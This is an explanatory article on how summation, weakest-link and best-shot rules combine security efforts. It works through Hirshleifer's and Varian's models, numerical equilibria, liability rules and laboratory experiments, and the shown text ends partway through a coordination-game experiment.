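# Weakest-link, best-shot and summation rules in security

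## How separate security efforts combine into one outcome

An aggregation rule is the function that turns separate contributions into one shared outcome. Three rules recur in the economics of security. Under summation, the outcome depends on the total of all contributions; under weakest link, on the smallest contribution; and under best shot, on the largest. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at UCLA, coined the names weakest link and best shot in 1983, in work on goods that a whole community shares. Later authors have applied the rules to military alliances, counterterrorism, software and power grids, where many people or parts contribute to protection and everyone shares the result.

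Hirshleifer called an aggregation rule a "social composition function". Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) describe it as combining individual contributions into a total available to society. Sandler (2006), in *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics*, uses the phrase "aggregation technology" for the same idea and argues that changing the rule can profoundly alter the implications for policy.

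### The island, the prize and the plain sum

Hirshleifer's example of weakest link is a low-lying island called Anarchia, whose inhabitants face destruction if the sea rises. Each owns a stretch of the coast and decides how high a dike to build there. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), an economics blog post, retells the story with four landowners. If all four build high dikes, the island stays dry. If one of them, Carl, builds a low dike, the sea comes in over his land and floods his neighbor Andy's too, however high Andy's dike is.

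The best-shot rule applies to the opposite situation, where any one person's effort may secure a single prize of overwhelming importance to the community. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), an article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine *Econ Focus*, gives asteroid defense as an example. Once one interception succeeds, everybody is protected and a second interceptor adds nothing.

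Economists had traditionally assumed that the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Econ Focus gives the example of cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, where each country's cut adds to the total, but no country can do enough alone if the others keep polluting.

### Public goods and the basic terms of game theory

All three cases concern public goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good as non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from benefiting). National defense is the standard example. Free riding means contributing little or nothing because others' effort protects you too.

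The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* illustrates the temptation to free ride with a small example. Bob and Sally would each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 while Sally gains 100. Whatever Bob expects Sally to do, he does better by not paying, and Sally is in the same position, so nobody builds the station. The entry treats this as the "non-production" form of the problem, in which nobody actually free rides because there is no station to listen to.

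A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. For Bob and Sally, the only equilibrium is that neither pays. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a textbook game that shows how Anarchia differs. Two players each decide whether to contribute, at a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. Each player therefore nets 1 if both contribute, a lone contributor loses 1, and a player who does nothing always gets 0. Nobody can free-ride on a lone dike, because it protects nobody. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so there are two equilibria, one in which both contribute and one in which neither does.

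There is a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities, so that the opponent cannot predict it. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash 1950) describes it as a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, which are the definite actions open to that player. If the other player contributes with probability *p*, contributing earns 2*p* − 1 on average and abstaining earns 0. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so if both players decide by tossing a fair coin, neither can gain by doing anything else. On the island, this is a poor way to build dikes, because both players contribute only a quarter of the time. Unpredictability is useful in contests with an attacker.

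The rule affects people's incentives to contribute as well as how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary effort falls short by less under weakest link than under summation, and by more under best shot.

### The three formulas

The separate contributions are *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and the shared outcome is *X*. The table applies each formula to protection levels of 2, 5 and 8, and then raises one of them by one unit.

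| Rule | Formula | Levels 2, 5, 8 | Raise 2 to 3 | Raise 5 to 6 | Raise 8 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link | *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Best shot | *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The rule that applies affects where to spend a security budget. Under summation, an extra unit of protection helps equally wherever it is added. Under weakest link, it helps only at the least protected point, and under best shot, only at the most protected one.

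The figures 15, 2 and 8 in the column are combined contributions, not a ranking of safety. A score of 15 under summation need not mean a safer system than a score of 2 under weakest link, because a further step must translate each combined figure into a chance of staying safe. Varian separates these two steps in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. One function, *F*, combines the efforts, and another, *P*, turns the result into the probability that the system works. *P* rises with *F*, but at a decreasing rate.

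The three rules can also be written as weighted sums. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a diagram in his original paper, Hirshleifer (1985) ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, weights each one and adds them up. If every weight is 1, the result is summation. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and all others have weight 0, the result is weakest link. Weights that fall off gradually lie in between. For example, with weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the levels 2, 5 and 8 combine to 2 + 2.5 + 2, or 6.5. The outcome then depends most on the weakest member, but also on the others. Putting all the weight on the largest contribution would produce best shot, but Hirshleifer had only descending weights in mind.

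### Three ways to wall a city

Hal Varian, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the rules to computing, where a system's reliability depends on teams of programmers and system administrators. He used city walls as an example to explain the rules.

In his picture of summation, which he calls "total effort", a single wall defends the city. The wall's strength is the sum of the builders' efforts, and the chance of a successful defense depends on that strength. If three builders contribute 2, 5 and 8, the wall has a strength of 15, and an outside observer can't tell who contributed least.

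In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height and the chance of success depends on its lowest point. If the same three builders each build their own stretch, the city is only as safe as the lowest stretch, which has height 2. The Anarchia example follows the same rule, but the threat there is the sea instead of an army.

Under the best-shot rule, only the highest of several walls matters. If the walls have heights of 2, 5 and 8, the two lower ones add no protection.

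Only the layout of the work differs between the cases, while the city and the labor stay the same. Varian adds that many real systems mix the three cases. His cases became standard in the field. For example, *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015), a paper on incentives to invest in security, lists them first among the models of interdependent security and uses a weighted form of total effort.

A defender can sometimes change the layout, which changes the rule. Brooks makes this objection to Anarchia itself. He takes a square island with two residents, one on the western half and one on the eastern. In the usual story, each builds a dike only along their own coast, a length equal to two sides of the square. But the western resident could also build down the middle of the island. The full enclosure would be 50% longer, so it would cost 50% more at any given height, and it would keep the western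 half dry even if the eastern neighbor built nothing. The two residents could then have different levels of protection, which the weakest-link formula rules out. Brooks concludes that the island is a poor example of the concept. It seems enough to conclude that the weakest-link rule holds where no defender can wall off a neighbor's failure, or where doing so costs too much.

### What the rule combines, and for whom

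"This system is a weakest link" is ambiguous unless we know what the rule combines and from whose side it describes the result.

On the island and in Varian's cities, the rule combines the efforts of different defenders. In other work, a single defender has several targets, where a target is anything an attacker can try to breach and a defender can protect. Kovenock and Roberson (2017) study such cases in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, with electrical grids, pipelines, water systems and computer networks in mind. To succeed, the defender must hold every target in their weakest-link network but only one in their best-shot network. They regard the two networks as the ends of a spectrum from maximal exposure to maximal redundancy. A rule can also combine layers of protection around one target, such as several walls around a city. Or it can combine losses, as in the models Kovenock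 and Roberson contrast with their own, where the defender's payoff is the sum of the values of the targets that survive.

Suppose three separate targets have protection levels of 2, 5 and 8, and an attacker brings a strength of 4 to each, enough to overcome any lower protection. The target at 2 falls and the other two hold. Under the weakest-link rule, the defender needs all three, so the defense fails. Under the best-shot rule, any one is enough, so it succeeds. Under the summation rule, the losses add up, so if the targets are equally valuable, the defender loses a third of the total value. The choice of rule matters only when the attacker can breach some targets but not all. An attacker of strength 1 would breach none and an attacker of strength 9 would breach all three, so in each case the outcome would be the same under all three rules.

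One system can follow several rules at once. Kovenock and Roberson allow for this by grouping targets into sub-networks, some of the weakest-link type and some of the best-shot type, and by supposing that the loss of any one sub-network may disable the whole. A company could fit that description if it had several entrances, each with two locks. An intruder must open both locks at an entrance but needs only one entrance. (Engineers describe such arrangements as series and parallel systems.)

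Then there is the matter of sides. If the defender must hold every target, the attacker needs only one, so the defender's weakest link is the attacker's best shot. It works the other way too: where the defender needs to keep only one target, the attacker must take them all. The reason is a small piece of arithmetic. Subtract the attacker's strength of 4 from the protection levels above, and the defender's margins are −2, 1 and 4. The smallest, −2, settles whether all the targets hold. From the attacker's side every margin changes sign, to 2, −1 and −4, and now the largest, 2, settles whether any target falls. In general, for margins *m*₁ to *m*ₙ,

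max(−*m*₁, …, −*m*ₙ) = −min(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ).

A sum behaves differently, because reversing the signs of its parts only reverses the sign of the total. When damage is additive, meaning that total harm is the sum of the harms at each target, the outcome is therefore a sum for both defender and attacker, as long as the attacker values each target as the defender does.

Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, model a contest between two groups. The defending group is as strong as the lowest effort among its members, and the attacking group is as strong as the highest. In their computing example, a virus that captures one part of a system of software operations infects the whole system, and only one of the virus writers has to get in.

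The same people can be attackers in one situation and defenders in another. When intelligence agencies hunt for a terrorist plot, they are the attackers and succeed if any one of them uncovers it, while the terrorists must keep every part hidden. When the terrorists strike, the agencies become the defenders and fail if any one attack succeeds. Whether counterterrorism is a best-shot or weakest-link problem therefore depends on which role the agencies are playing. Neither label settles which side has the advantage, because it describes what each side needs to do but not how much effort or money that takes.

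### One breach or a running total

A breach is a successful attack on one target, and its value depends on what that target holds. A thief who breaks into one of ten identical vaults gets a tenth of the money, while a spy who breaks into one of ten offices with copies of the same secret gets the whole secret, even if the locks and the intruders' skill are the same.

How do the choices and prospects of attackers and defenders differ between the spy's case, where one breach is enough, and the thief's, where damage adds up? Which case better describes attacks by an autonomous AI attacker on computer systems, infrastructure and finance? An autonomous AI attacker is an AI system that plans and carries out an attack with little or no human direction, whether or not someone ordered it. If such a system could attack a great many targets at once, it would have many chances at the one breach a spy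 needs, and could also steal from many targets as a thief would.

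## Summation and best shot among defenders

When several defenders share a system, each would rather someone else paid for its protection. Under summation and best shot, a defender can realistically hope for this, because one defender's effort can protect all the others.

Pooled monitoring is a security good of the summation kind. If several banks lend analysts to a shared team that watches their networks for intruders, every hour of watching adds to the total, whichever bank pays for it. A patch, which is a piece of code that repairs a flaw in a program, is a best-shot good. Once one party has written a patch that works, every user of the program can have it, and a second patch for the same flaw adds nothing. (Installing the patch is a separate task, which each user has to do for themselves.)

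### Varian's model

Varian built a simple model to find out who does the work in such cases, and how much of it. Each agent, who might be a company or a system administrator, chooses a level of effort *x*ᵢ and pays *c*ᵢ for each unit. As before, the system works with probability *P*(*F*), where *F* is the aggregation rule. A working system is worth *v*ᵢ to agent *i*, whose expected payoff is therefore

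*P*(*F*)·*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ.

Every agent benefits from everybody's effort, through *F*, but pays only for its own.

Suppose a system works with probability *P*(*F*) = 1 − *e*^(−*F*), where *F* is the agents' combined effort. With no effort the system is certain to fail. One unit of effort gives it a 63% chance of working, and a second unit raises that to 86%. Each of the two agents values a working system at 1. A unit of effort costs 0.25 for agent 1 and 0.20 for agent 2.

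### Why one agent does all the work under summation

An agent keeps adding effort as long as the next bit is worth more than it costs. A little more effort raises the chance that the system works at the rate *P*′(*F*), the slope of *P*, so agent *i* stops where

*v*ᵢ·*P*′(*F*) = *c*ᵢ.

The agent's target is the combined effort that satisfies this equation. The slope falls as *F* rises, so an agent with a higher benefit-to-cost ratio, *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ, has a higher target.

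In the example, the slope is *e*^(−*F*), which is also the probability that the system fails. Each agent therefore wants to reduce that probability only to its own unit cost. This is 0.25 for agent 1, which requires a combined effort of ln 4, or about 1.39, and 0.20 for agent 2, which requires ln 5, or about 1.61.

Under summation, each agent cares only about the total and contributes just enough to bring it up to its own target. Suppose agent 1 starts by contributing its target of 1.39. Agent 2's target is 1.61, so it adds 0.22. The total is now above agent 1's target, so agent 1 cuts back by 0.22, and agent 2 makes up the difference. After seven cuts, agent 1 contributes nothing and agent 2 contributes 1.61.

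No other outcome is a Nash equilibrium. If the total is below 1.61, agent 2 adds to it. If it is above 1.61, whoever is contributing cuts back. At exactly 1.61, agent 1 still saves money by withdrawing anything it contributes. In equilibrium, agent 1 therefore does nothing, and the system works with probability 0.80. In Varian's general statement, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines the system's reliability, and all the others free ride. If agents tie for the highest ratio, they share a target, and any division of the work among them is an equilibrium.

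Agent 2 is better at security but ends up worse off here, with a payoff of 0.48 after subtracting the cost of its effort, compared with 0.80 for agent 1.

Free riding takes this all-or-nothing form because the model assumes that every unit of effort costs an agent the same, however much the agent has already done. If each extra hour cost more than the last, as overtime does, both agents could end up contributing. The result is therefore best read as a tendency for the work to fall on whoever values security most relative to their cost of effort.

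The two agents' combined payoff is largest when total effort *F* satisfies 2*e*^(−*F*) = 0.20, where the left side counts the benefit of extra effort to both agents. The system then works with probability 0.90. Agent 2 should still do all the work, because its effort costs less, but it should do 2.30 units instead of 1.61. It won't do this on its own, because the extra effort would lower its payoff from 0.48 to 0.44 while raising agent 1's from 0.80 to 0.90. Agent 1 could pay agent 2 any sum between about 0.04 and 0.10 for the extra effort and both would gain, provided they could agree on a contract and enforce it.

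In addition, the wrong agent sometimes does the work. Suppose a hospital values a working system at 2 and pays 0.30 per unit of effort, while its software supplier values the system at 1 and pays 0.20. The hospital has the higher ratio of value to cost, 6.7 against 5, so it does all the work, and the system works with probability 0.85. At the optimum, the supplier would do all the work because its cost is lower, and the probability would be 0.93.

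### What more agents change

Under summation with identical agents, a larger group does not protect itself better than a smaller one, even though more people have a stake in the result. If every agent values the system at 1 and pays 0.20 per unit of effort, each wants to stop when the probability of failure falls to 0.20, however many others there are. But the total effort that would be best for the group rises with its size, because each unit benefits more people.

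| Number of agents | Reliability at equilibrium | Reliability at the optimum | Total cost at equilibrium ÷ total cost at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 2.36 |

The last column uses the price of anarchy, which *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) applies to a similar model with any number of users. This measure is the group's total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost it could achieve, counting both expected losses and security spending. Ten self-interested agents bear more than twice the cost they need to. Their system fails ten times as often as it should, although each agent loses no more from a failure than a lone agent would.

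Under summation, a larger group does tend to be more reliable when its agents have different costs. Varian observes that it is more likely to include somebody with a very low cost, and that agent sets the level for everyone. If each agent's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.10 and 0.50, the average reliability at equilibrium is 0.70 with one agent, 0.80 with three and 0.86 with nine. The improvement comes entirely from having a lower-cost agent in the group, and the gap between the equilibrium and the optimum still widens as the group grows.

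### Charging the cheapest protector

A fine can close the gap. Varian shows that under summation it should fall on the agent who can reduce the probability of failure at the lowest cost, and should equal everyone else's losses. In the two-agent example, agent 2 would pay a fine of 1 whenever the system failed. Including its own loss, each failure would cost agent 2 a total of 2, so it would work until 2*e*^(−*F*) = 0.20, which is the optimum. Lawyers call this the doctrine of the "least-cost avoider".

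Whether the money goes to the state or to agent 1 matters little in this example. If agent 1 receives it as compensation, agent 1 gets 1 whether or not the system works and has no reason to contribute, but at the optimum agent 1 contributes nothing anyway. Varian calls this result "somewhat delicate", because in a more general model compensation would distort the victims' behavior. A large enough payment could even make an agent want to be injured. He also expects real system failures to bring many plaintiffs, each asking for as much as possible.

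The rule requires a court or regulator to know which agent can protect the system at the lowest cost, and fining the wrong one can be worse than imposing no fine. If agent 1 had to pay the fine instead, it would work until 2*e*^(−*F*) = 0.25. Reliability would rise to 0.875, and agent 2 would stop working. But agent 1's effort costs more, and the two agents' combined payoff, not counting the fine itself, would be 1.23, compared with 1.28 if neither agent were fined.

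Naghizadeh and Liu point out that liability is also a costly instrument, because it is hard to determine the cause of damage accurately. Varian also cites the legal scholar Steven Shavell, who holds that the least-cost-avoider doctrine is correct only in rather special circumstances. Summation is one of them, whereas weakest link calls for a standard of due care.

The fine may also drive away the agent who can protect the system at the lowest cost, agent 2. In a group of ten, its fine would be 9, to match the losses of the nine others, and its expected payoff at the optimal effort would be 0.02. In a group of eleven, that payoff would be slightly negative, so agent 2 would do better to abandon the system. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program would be in much the same position if the law made them liable for every user's losses.

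Naghizadeh and Liu propose that the beneficiaries pay instead. Every user sends a regulator a proposal for how much each user should invest and at what price. The regulator averages the proposed investments and uses taxes to penalize disagreement. At equilibrium the proposals agree, the investments are optimal, and each user pays the others in proportion to what their efforts are worth to it. This is a formal version of the bargain in which agent 1 pays agent 2 to do more. But Naghizadeh and Liu acknowledge that a user may prefer to free-ride by staying out and benefiting from the members' investments, so a government might have to make participation compulsory.

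### Who volunteers under best shot

Varian's 2002 draft calls the best-shot case "equivalent to the linear case", meaning summation, and says that only the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will contribute in equilibrium. The example shows that other outcomes are also possible.

Suppose that agent 2 supplies 1.61 units. Agent 1 has no reason to add anything, since a smaller effort is wasted and a larger one is not worth its cost. So the outcome that Varian describes is an equilibrium under best shot too. Now suppose instead that agent 1 supplies its own target of 1.39 units and agent 2 does nothing. The system works with probability 0.75, which is less than agent 2 would like. Under summation, agent 2 would add the missing 0.22 units, at a cost of about 0.045, and gain 0.05. Under best shot, only the larger effort counts, so agent 2 would have to supply all 1.61 units itself,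 at a cost of 0.32, for the same gain. Agent 2 does better to supply nothing and accept the probability of 0.75, which leaves agent 1 as the sole provider.

The draft is therefore right that only one agent works in each of these equilibria, but wrong that it must be the one with the highest ratio. Jhih-Hua Jhang-Li's 2006 lecture slides on Varian's paper give the general condition. If *x̄*₁ and *x̄*₂ are the two targets, the agent with the lower ratio can be the sole provider when

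*v*₂·*P*(*x̄*₁) > *v*₂·*P*(*x̄*₂) − *c*₂·*x̄*₂.

The left side is agent 2's payoff from free riding on agent 1, and the right side is its payoff from doing the whole job itself. In the example these are 0.75 and 0.48, so the condition holds easily. It would fail only if agent 1's cost rose above about 0.52, more than two and a half times agent 2's, because agent 1 would then make so little effort that agent 2 would rather do the job itself.

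Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary effort falls further short under best shot than under summation. This holds in the example only if agent 1 provides the effort. If agent 2 provides it, the shortfall is the same under both rules. Fining the least-cost avoider does not solve the problem either. Even if agent 2 had to pay 1 after every failure, it would expect 0.50 from free riding on agent 1 and 0.34 from taking over the job, so it would still leave the work to agent 1.

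Both agents would like the other to volunteer, and the model alone cannot predict which of them will. Differences in their costs may help them guess. *Open Source Code as a Public Good*, an article in the *LBJ Journal of Public Affairs*, reports a model in which a programmer writes software if the ratio of its private value to its private cost is high enough. It also describes the likely volunteer as someone young who strongly needs the program, has low costs, and enjoys the work and giving things away. This description reduces the number of candidates, but if several programmers fit it, each may still wait for another to begin.

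If nobody can tell who will act, the agents may randomize. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Group efforts when performance is determined by the “best shot”*, study the mixed-strategy equilibrium in which all active contributors behave alike. They find that adding contributors lowers both individual efforts and the level of the public good. With the numbers used here, two identical agents with a cost of 0.20 would each do nothing a fifth of the time and otherwise choose some effort up to 1.61. The system would work with an average probability of 0.64, compared with 0.80 if one of them acted alone. Each would earn 0.48, no more than by working alone, because duplicated work and occasions when neither does enough cancel the benefit of having a partner. With ten agents, each would do nothing about 84% of the time, the chance that nobody acted would be 17%, and average reliability would fall to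 0.51.

Guards and monitoring teams can also free ride. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short theoretical paper on teams that monitor a system, concludes that more redundancy can make a system less reliable, because every existing member relaxes when new members join. Whether the larger team is still safer depends on how quickly the cost of monitoring falls as each member relaxes.

Varian also considers agents who move in turn, with the second seeing what the first has done. This removes the uncertainty but does not always help. Suppose agent 2 moves first and commits to doing nothing, perhaps by closing its security team before agent 1 sets a budget. Agent 1 then supplies 1.39 units, and agent 2 gets a reliability of 0.75 without contributing. This works even under summation, as long as agent 2 cannot add effort later. When both choose at once under summation, agent 1 has no reason to believe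 that agent 2 will do nothing, because agent 2 would want to fill the gap. Varian concludes that moving in sequence never makes the system more reliable under summation and can make it less so. When agents do move in sequence, security is highest if the agent with the lower ratio goes first, because it will contribute nothing and leave the work to the agent who cares more.

### Volunteers in the laboratory

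Bargaining experiments had given reason to doubt that real people would let one person carry the whole burden. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of, say, $10. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept almost any offer, so the first should offer next to nothing. In practice the most common offer is half, and people often reject offers below 30%.

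In *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, Prasnikar and Roth (1992) compared the ultimatum game with Harrison and Hirshleifer's two-person best-shot game. Theory predicts equally lopsided results in both. In the best-shot game, it predicts that the first player contributes nothing and the second pays for everything. Subjects commonly played the best-shot game as theory predicts but rarely did so in the ultimatum game. Prasnikar and Roth attributed the difference to how generosity affects the first player. In the ultimatum game, a more generous offer is more likely to be accepted. In the best-shot game, a contribution from the first player gives the second a reason to contribute nothing, which leaves the first player paying for everything.

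Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair*, tested this explanation by comparing best shot with summation. They recruited 126 economics students at the University of Wisconsin, with 42 in each of three games. Each student played 14 rounds as either "Red" or "Blue", with a changing, anonymous partner, and bought units of a shared good at 10 cents each. Acting alone, Red would want 9 units and Blue 8. In one summation game, both players chose at the same time. In the other, and in the best-shot game, Red chose first and Blue could see Red's choice. The last two columns of the table cover the final five rounds.

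| Game | Predicted purchases (Red, Blue) | Predicted earnings per round (Red, Blue) | Plays that matched the prediction | Average level of the good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation, both at once | 9, 0 | $0.35, $1.25 | 1% | 7.16 |
| Summation, Red first | 0, 8 | $1.14, $0.35 | 17% | 6.55 |
| Best shot, Red first | 0, 8 | $1.14, $0.35 | 61% | 7.33 |

The extreme free riding predicted by Varian's summation equilibrium hardly ever appeared. When both players chose at the same time, Red and Blue bought almost the same amount on average in every round. Under best shot, most pairs settled on the predicted outcome by the middle of the session, and in the last five rounds 10 of the 21 first players bought nothing.

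Prasnikar and Roth's explanation cannot account for this difference. In all three games, a contribution from the player who should free ride reduces the other's reason to contribute, so play in all three should have moved toward the prediction. Andreoni and colleagues propose that people reject an unequal outcome when an alternative is both more equal and better for the player who would otherwise lose out. Summation offers such alternatives because two players can split the cost of 8 units and still get all 8. Under best shot, two players who each buy 8 units pay twice for what one could have bought alone.

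Fairness affected how players divided the contributions much more than how much protection the group got. In the two summation games, the efficient total was 17 units. Players who chose simultaneously bought 8.55 on average over the whole session, slightly less than the 9 that selfish players would have bought. This suggests that members who pool their monitoring may share the work more evenly than the model predicts but still do far too little.

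Rivalry between groups may raise their members' total effort. Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, ran contests between groups in which one strong player valued the prize more than the two weak players did. When the members' efforts were added together, all the players, including the weak ones, put in significantly more effort than theory predicts. But they were competing with another group for a prize, which may have motivated them in a way that routine monitoring does not.

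The best-shot result supports the idea that people will accept a single provider when sharing would be wasteful. It is weaker evidence of who will write a patch. Red always moved first in Andreoni and colleagues' best-shot game, so both players knew from the order of play who was expected to pay. Programmers who discover the same flaw at the same time have no such order.

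## Weakest link among defenders

Suppose twenty companies share a network, and an intruder who steals a password at any one of them can read everyone's files. A company can't leave security to the other nineteen, as it could the writing of a patch, because its own lapse would expose its files along with everyone else's. But its effort is wasted if any other company is careless, so how much it should do depends on how careful it expects the others to be.

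### A range of equilibria

In Varian's two-agent model, *F* is now the smaller of the two efforts. Agent 1, with a unit cost of 0.25, still wants no more than 1.39 units, and agent 2, with a unit cost of 0.20, wants no more than 1.61. These figures, which were targets for the total under summation, are now ceilings on each agent's own effort.

Below its ceiling, an agent does best to match the other exactly. If agent 2 supplies 1 unit, agent 1 gains nothing by supplying more, because only the smaller effort counts. If agent 1 supplies less, it loses more in reliability than it saves in cost. Once agent 2 goes above 1.39, agent 1 stops following. With *x̄*₁ and *x̄*₂ as the ceilings, the best responses are

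*x*₁ = min(*x*₂, *x̄*₁) and *x*₂ = min(*x*₁, *x̄*₂).

Every common level from 0 to 1.39 satisfies both equations, so every one of them is a Nash equilibrium.

| Effort by each agent | Reliability | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.268 | 0.293 | Yes |
| 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.382 | 0.432 | Yes |
| 1.39 (agent 1's ceiling) | 0.75 | 0.403 | 0.473 | Yes |
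| 1.49 (the optimum) | 0.775 | 0.402 | 0.477 | No |
| 1.61 (agent 2's ceiling) | 0.80 | 0.398 | 0.478 | No |

Both agents gain from every increase in effort up to 1.39, so Varian thinks it natural to expect the highest equilibrium, with a reliability of 0.75. In that equilibrium, the agent with the lowest benefit-cost ratio determines the system's reliability. But zero effort is also an equilibrium, as it was for the two players on Anarchia.

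If the agents take turns, only the highest equilibrium is left. When agent 1 goes first and supplies 1.39 units, agent 2 sees this and matches it. Committing to do nothing, which could benefit agent 1 under summation, would guarantee failure here. Varian notes that Hirshleifer used this argument to defend the highest equilibrium as the reasonable outcome.

### How far the best equilibrium falls short

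Raising the shared level *x* by one unit costs the two agents 0.45 in total, so their combined payoff is largest where 2*e*^(−*x*) = 0.45. Each then supplies 1.49 units, and the system works with probability 0.775. In the best equilibrium, their combined payoff is only about 0.003 below this maximum, compared with a shortfall of about 0.06 under summation.

Hirshleifer's 1985 correction places the optimum in the same region. A diagram in his original paper showed the agents' preferences with the wrong shape, although his argument did not depend on the mistake. In the corrected version, the equilibrium lies at the lower of the two ceilings and the efficient level somewhere between them. In that range, one agent can gain only if the other loses. In a move from 1.39 to 1.49, for example, agent 1 loses about 0.001 and agent 2 gains about 0.004.

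Underprovision is milder than under summation, where one agent bears the whole cost of an increase that benefits both, because here both agents share that cost. If they have identical costs and values, the ratio of cost to benefit is the same for each agent as for the group, so each prefers the level of effort that is best for the group. Varian shows that the best equilibrium and the optimum then coincide for a group of any size. Ten agents with a unit cost of 0.20 would reach a reliability of 0.80, and more effort would not increase their combined payoff.

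Under weakest link, the best equilibrium here gives a reliability of 0.75, only slightly below the optimum of 0.775. Both are lower than under summation, where the equilibrium gives 0.80 and the optimum 0.90. Protection costs more under weakest link because every agent has to supply it, whereas under summation the agent with the lowest cost can supply it alone.

### Why larger groups are less reliable

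Varian also finds that systems become less reliable under weakest link as more agents with varied costs join. This is consistent with Hirshleifer's result, which compares the equilibrium with the optimum for a given group rather than comparing groups of different sizes. The table shows average reliability when unit costs vary between 0.10 and 0.50, as in the summation example.

| Number of agents | Weakest link, best equilibrium | Weakest link, optimum | Summation, equilibrium | Summation, optimum |
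|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The best equilibrium depends on the highest cost in the group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom security is very expensive. The optimum depends on the average cost, which doesn't tend to rise or fall as the group grows.

With nine agents, Hirshleifer's result still holds for effort. The shared level is about 0.43 units too low under weakest link, while total effort is 2.20 units too low under summation. But the result no longer holds for reliability, which is 16 percentage points too low under weakest link and 12 under summation. A small shortfall in effort does more damage when a system is already unreliable.

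One member with a high unit cost is enough to lower the whole group's reliability. If a third agent with a unit cost of 0.50 joins the original two, it will supply at most 0.69 units. The other two have no reason to supply more, so reliability falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The optimal reliability for the three is 0.68. Reaching it would lower the newcomer's net payoff by about 0.05 and raise the others' combined payoff by 0.16, so they could pay the newcomer to supply more and all three would benefit. A large company makes this kind of bargain when it pays for its small suppliers' security.

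### Why a duty of care works

Strict liability does not work under weakest link. It makes one agent compensate the other for every failure, however careless the victim was. If agent 1 must cover agent 2's losses, agent 2 receives 1 whether or not the system works, so it makes no effort. This did no harm under summation, because the compensated agent's effort was not needed, but under weakest link it makes the system fail.

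Fining both agents does not solve the problem either. If each had to pay the state 1 after every failure, their ceilings would rise to 2.08 and 2.30, and the best equilibrium for them would be an effort of 2.08, which is too high. Even before subtracting the fines, their combined payoff would be 0.814, compared with 0.876 without fines.

Varian's solution is a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of due care at the optimal effort, which is 1.49 units in the example. After a failure, an agent who fell short of the standard pays for the other's loss, and an agent who met it owes nothing. If agent 2 meets the standard, agent 1 does best to meet it too. Below 1.49 units, agent 1 is responsible for both agents' losses, and more effort reduces the expected size of both. Beyond 1.49, extra effort by agent 1 is wasted because agent 2 does no more.

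Varian adds that many other equilibria remain, and that the legal standard helps agents settle on the most efficient one. In this example, the rule also prevents zero effort by both agents from being an equilibrium, provided the court always enforces it. Even if agent 1 expects agent 2 to do nothing, it is better off spending 0.37 to meet the standard than owing 1 when failure is certain. Zero effort by both becomes an equilibrium again only if the chance of having to pay falls below about 30%. A court may well struggle to keep the chance above that level if it has to reconstruct what each company did before a breach. It would also need to know both agents' costs to set the standard correctly.

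### Do people reach the best equilibrium?

Everything so far assumes that agents settle on the highest equilibrium. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested all three rules in the laboratory. Subjects' choices strongly confirmed the theory under every rule when they moved in turn, but subjects made only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal when they submitted sealed choices at the same time. Sealed choices are the harder test of whether people can find the best equilibrium, because moving in turn removes the need to guess what others will choose.

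The best-known evidence on simultaneous choices comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without communicating. In each round a student earned

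$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. After each round the students learned the lowest choice and played again with the same group.

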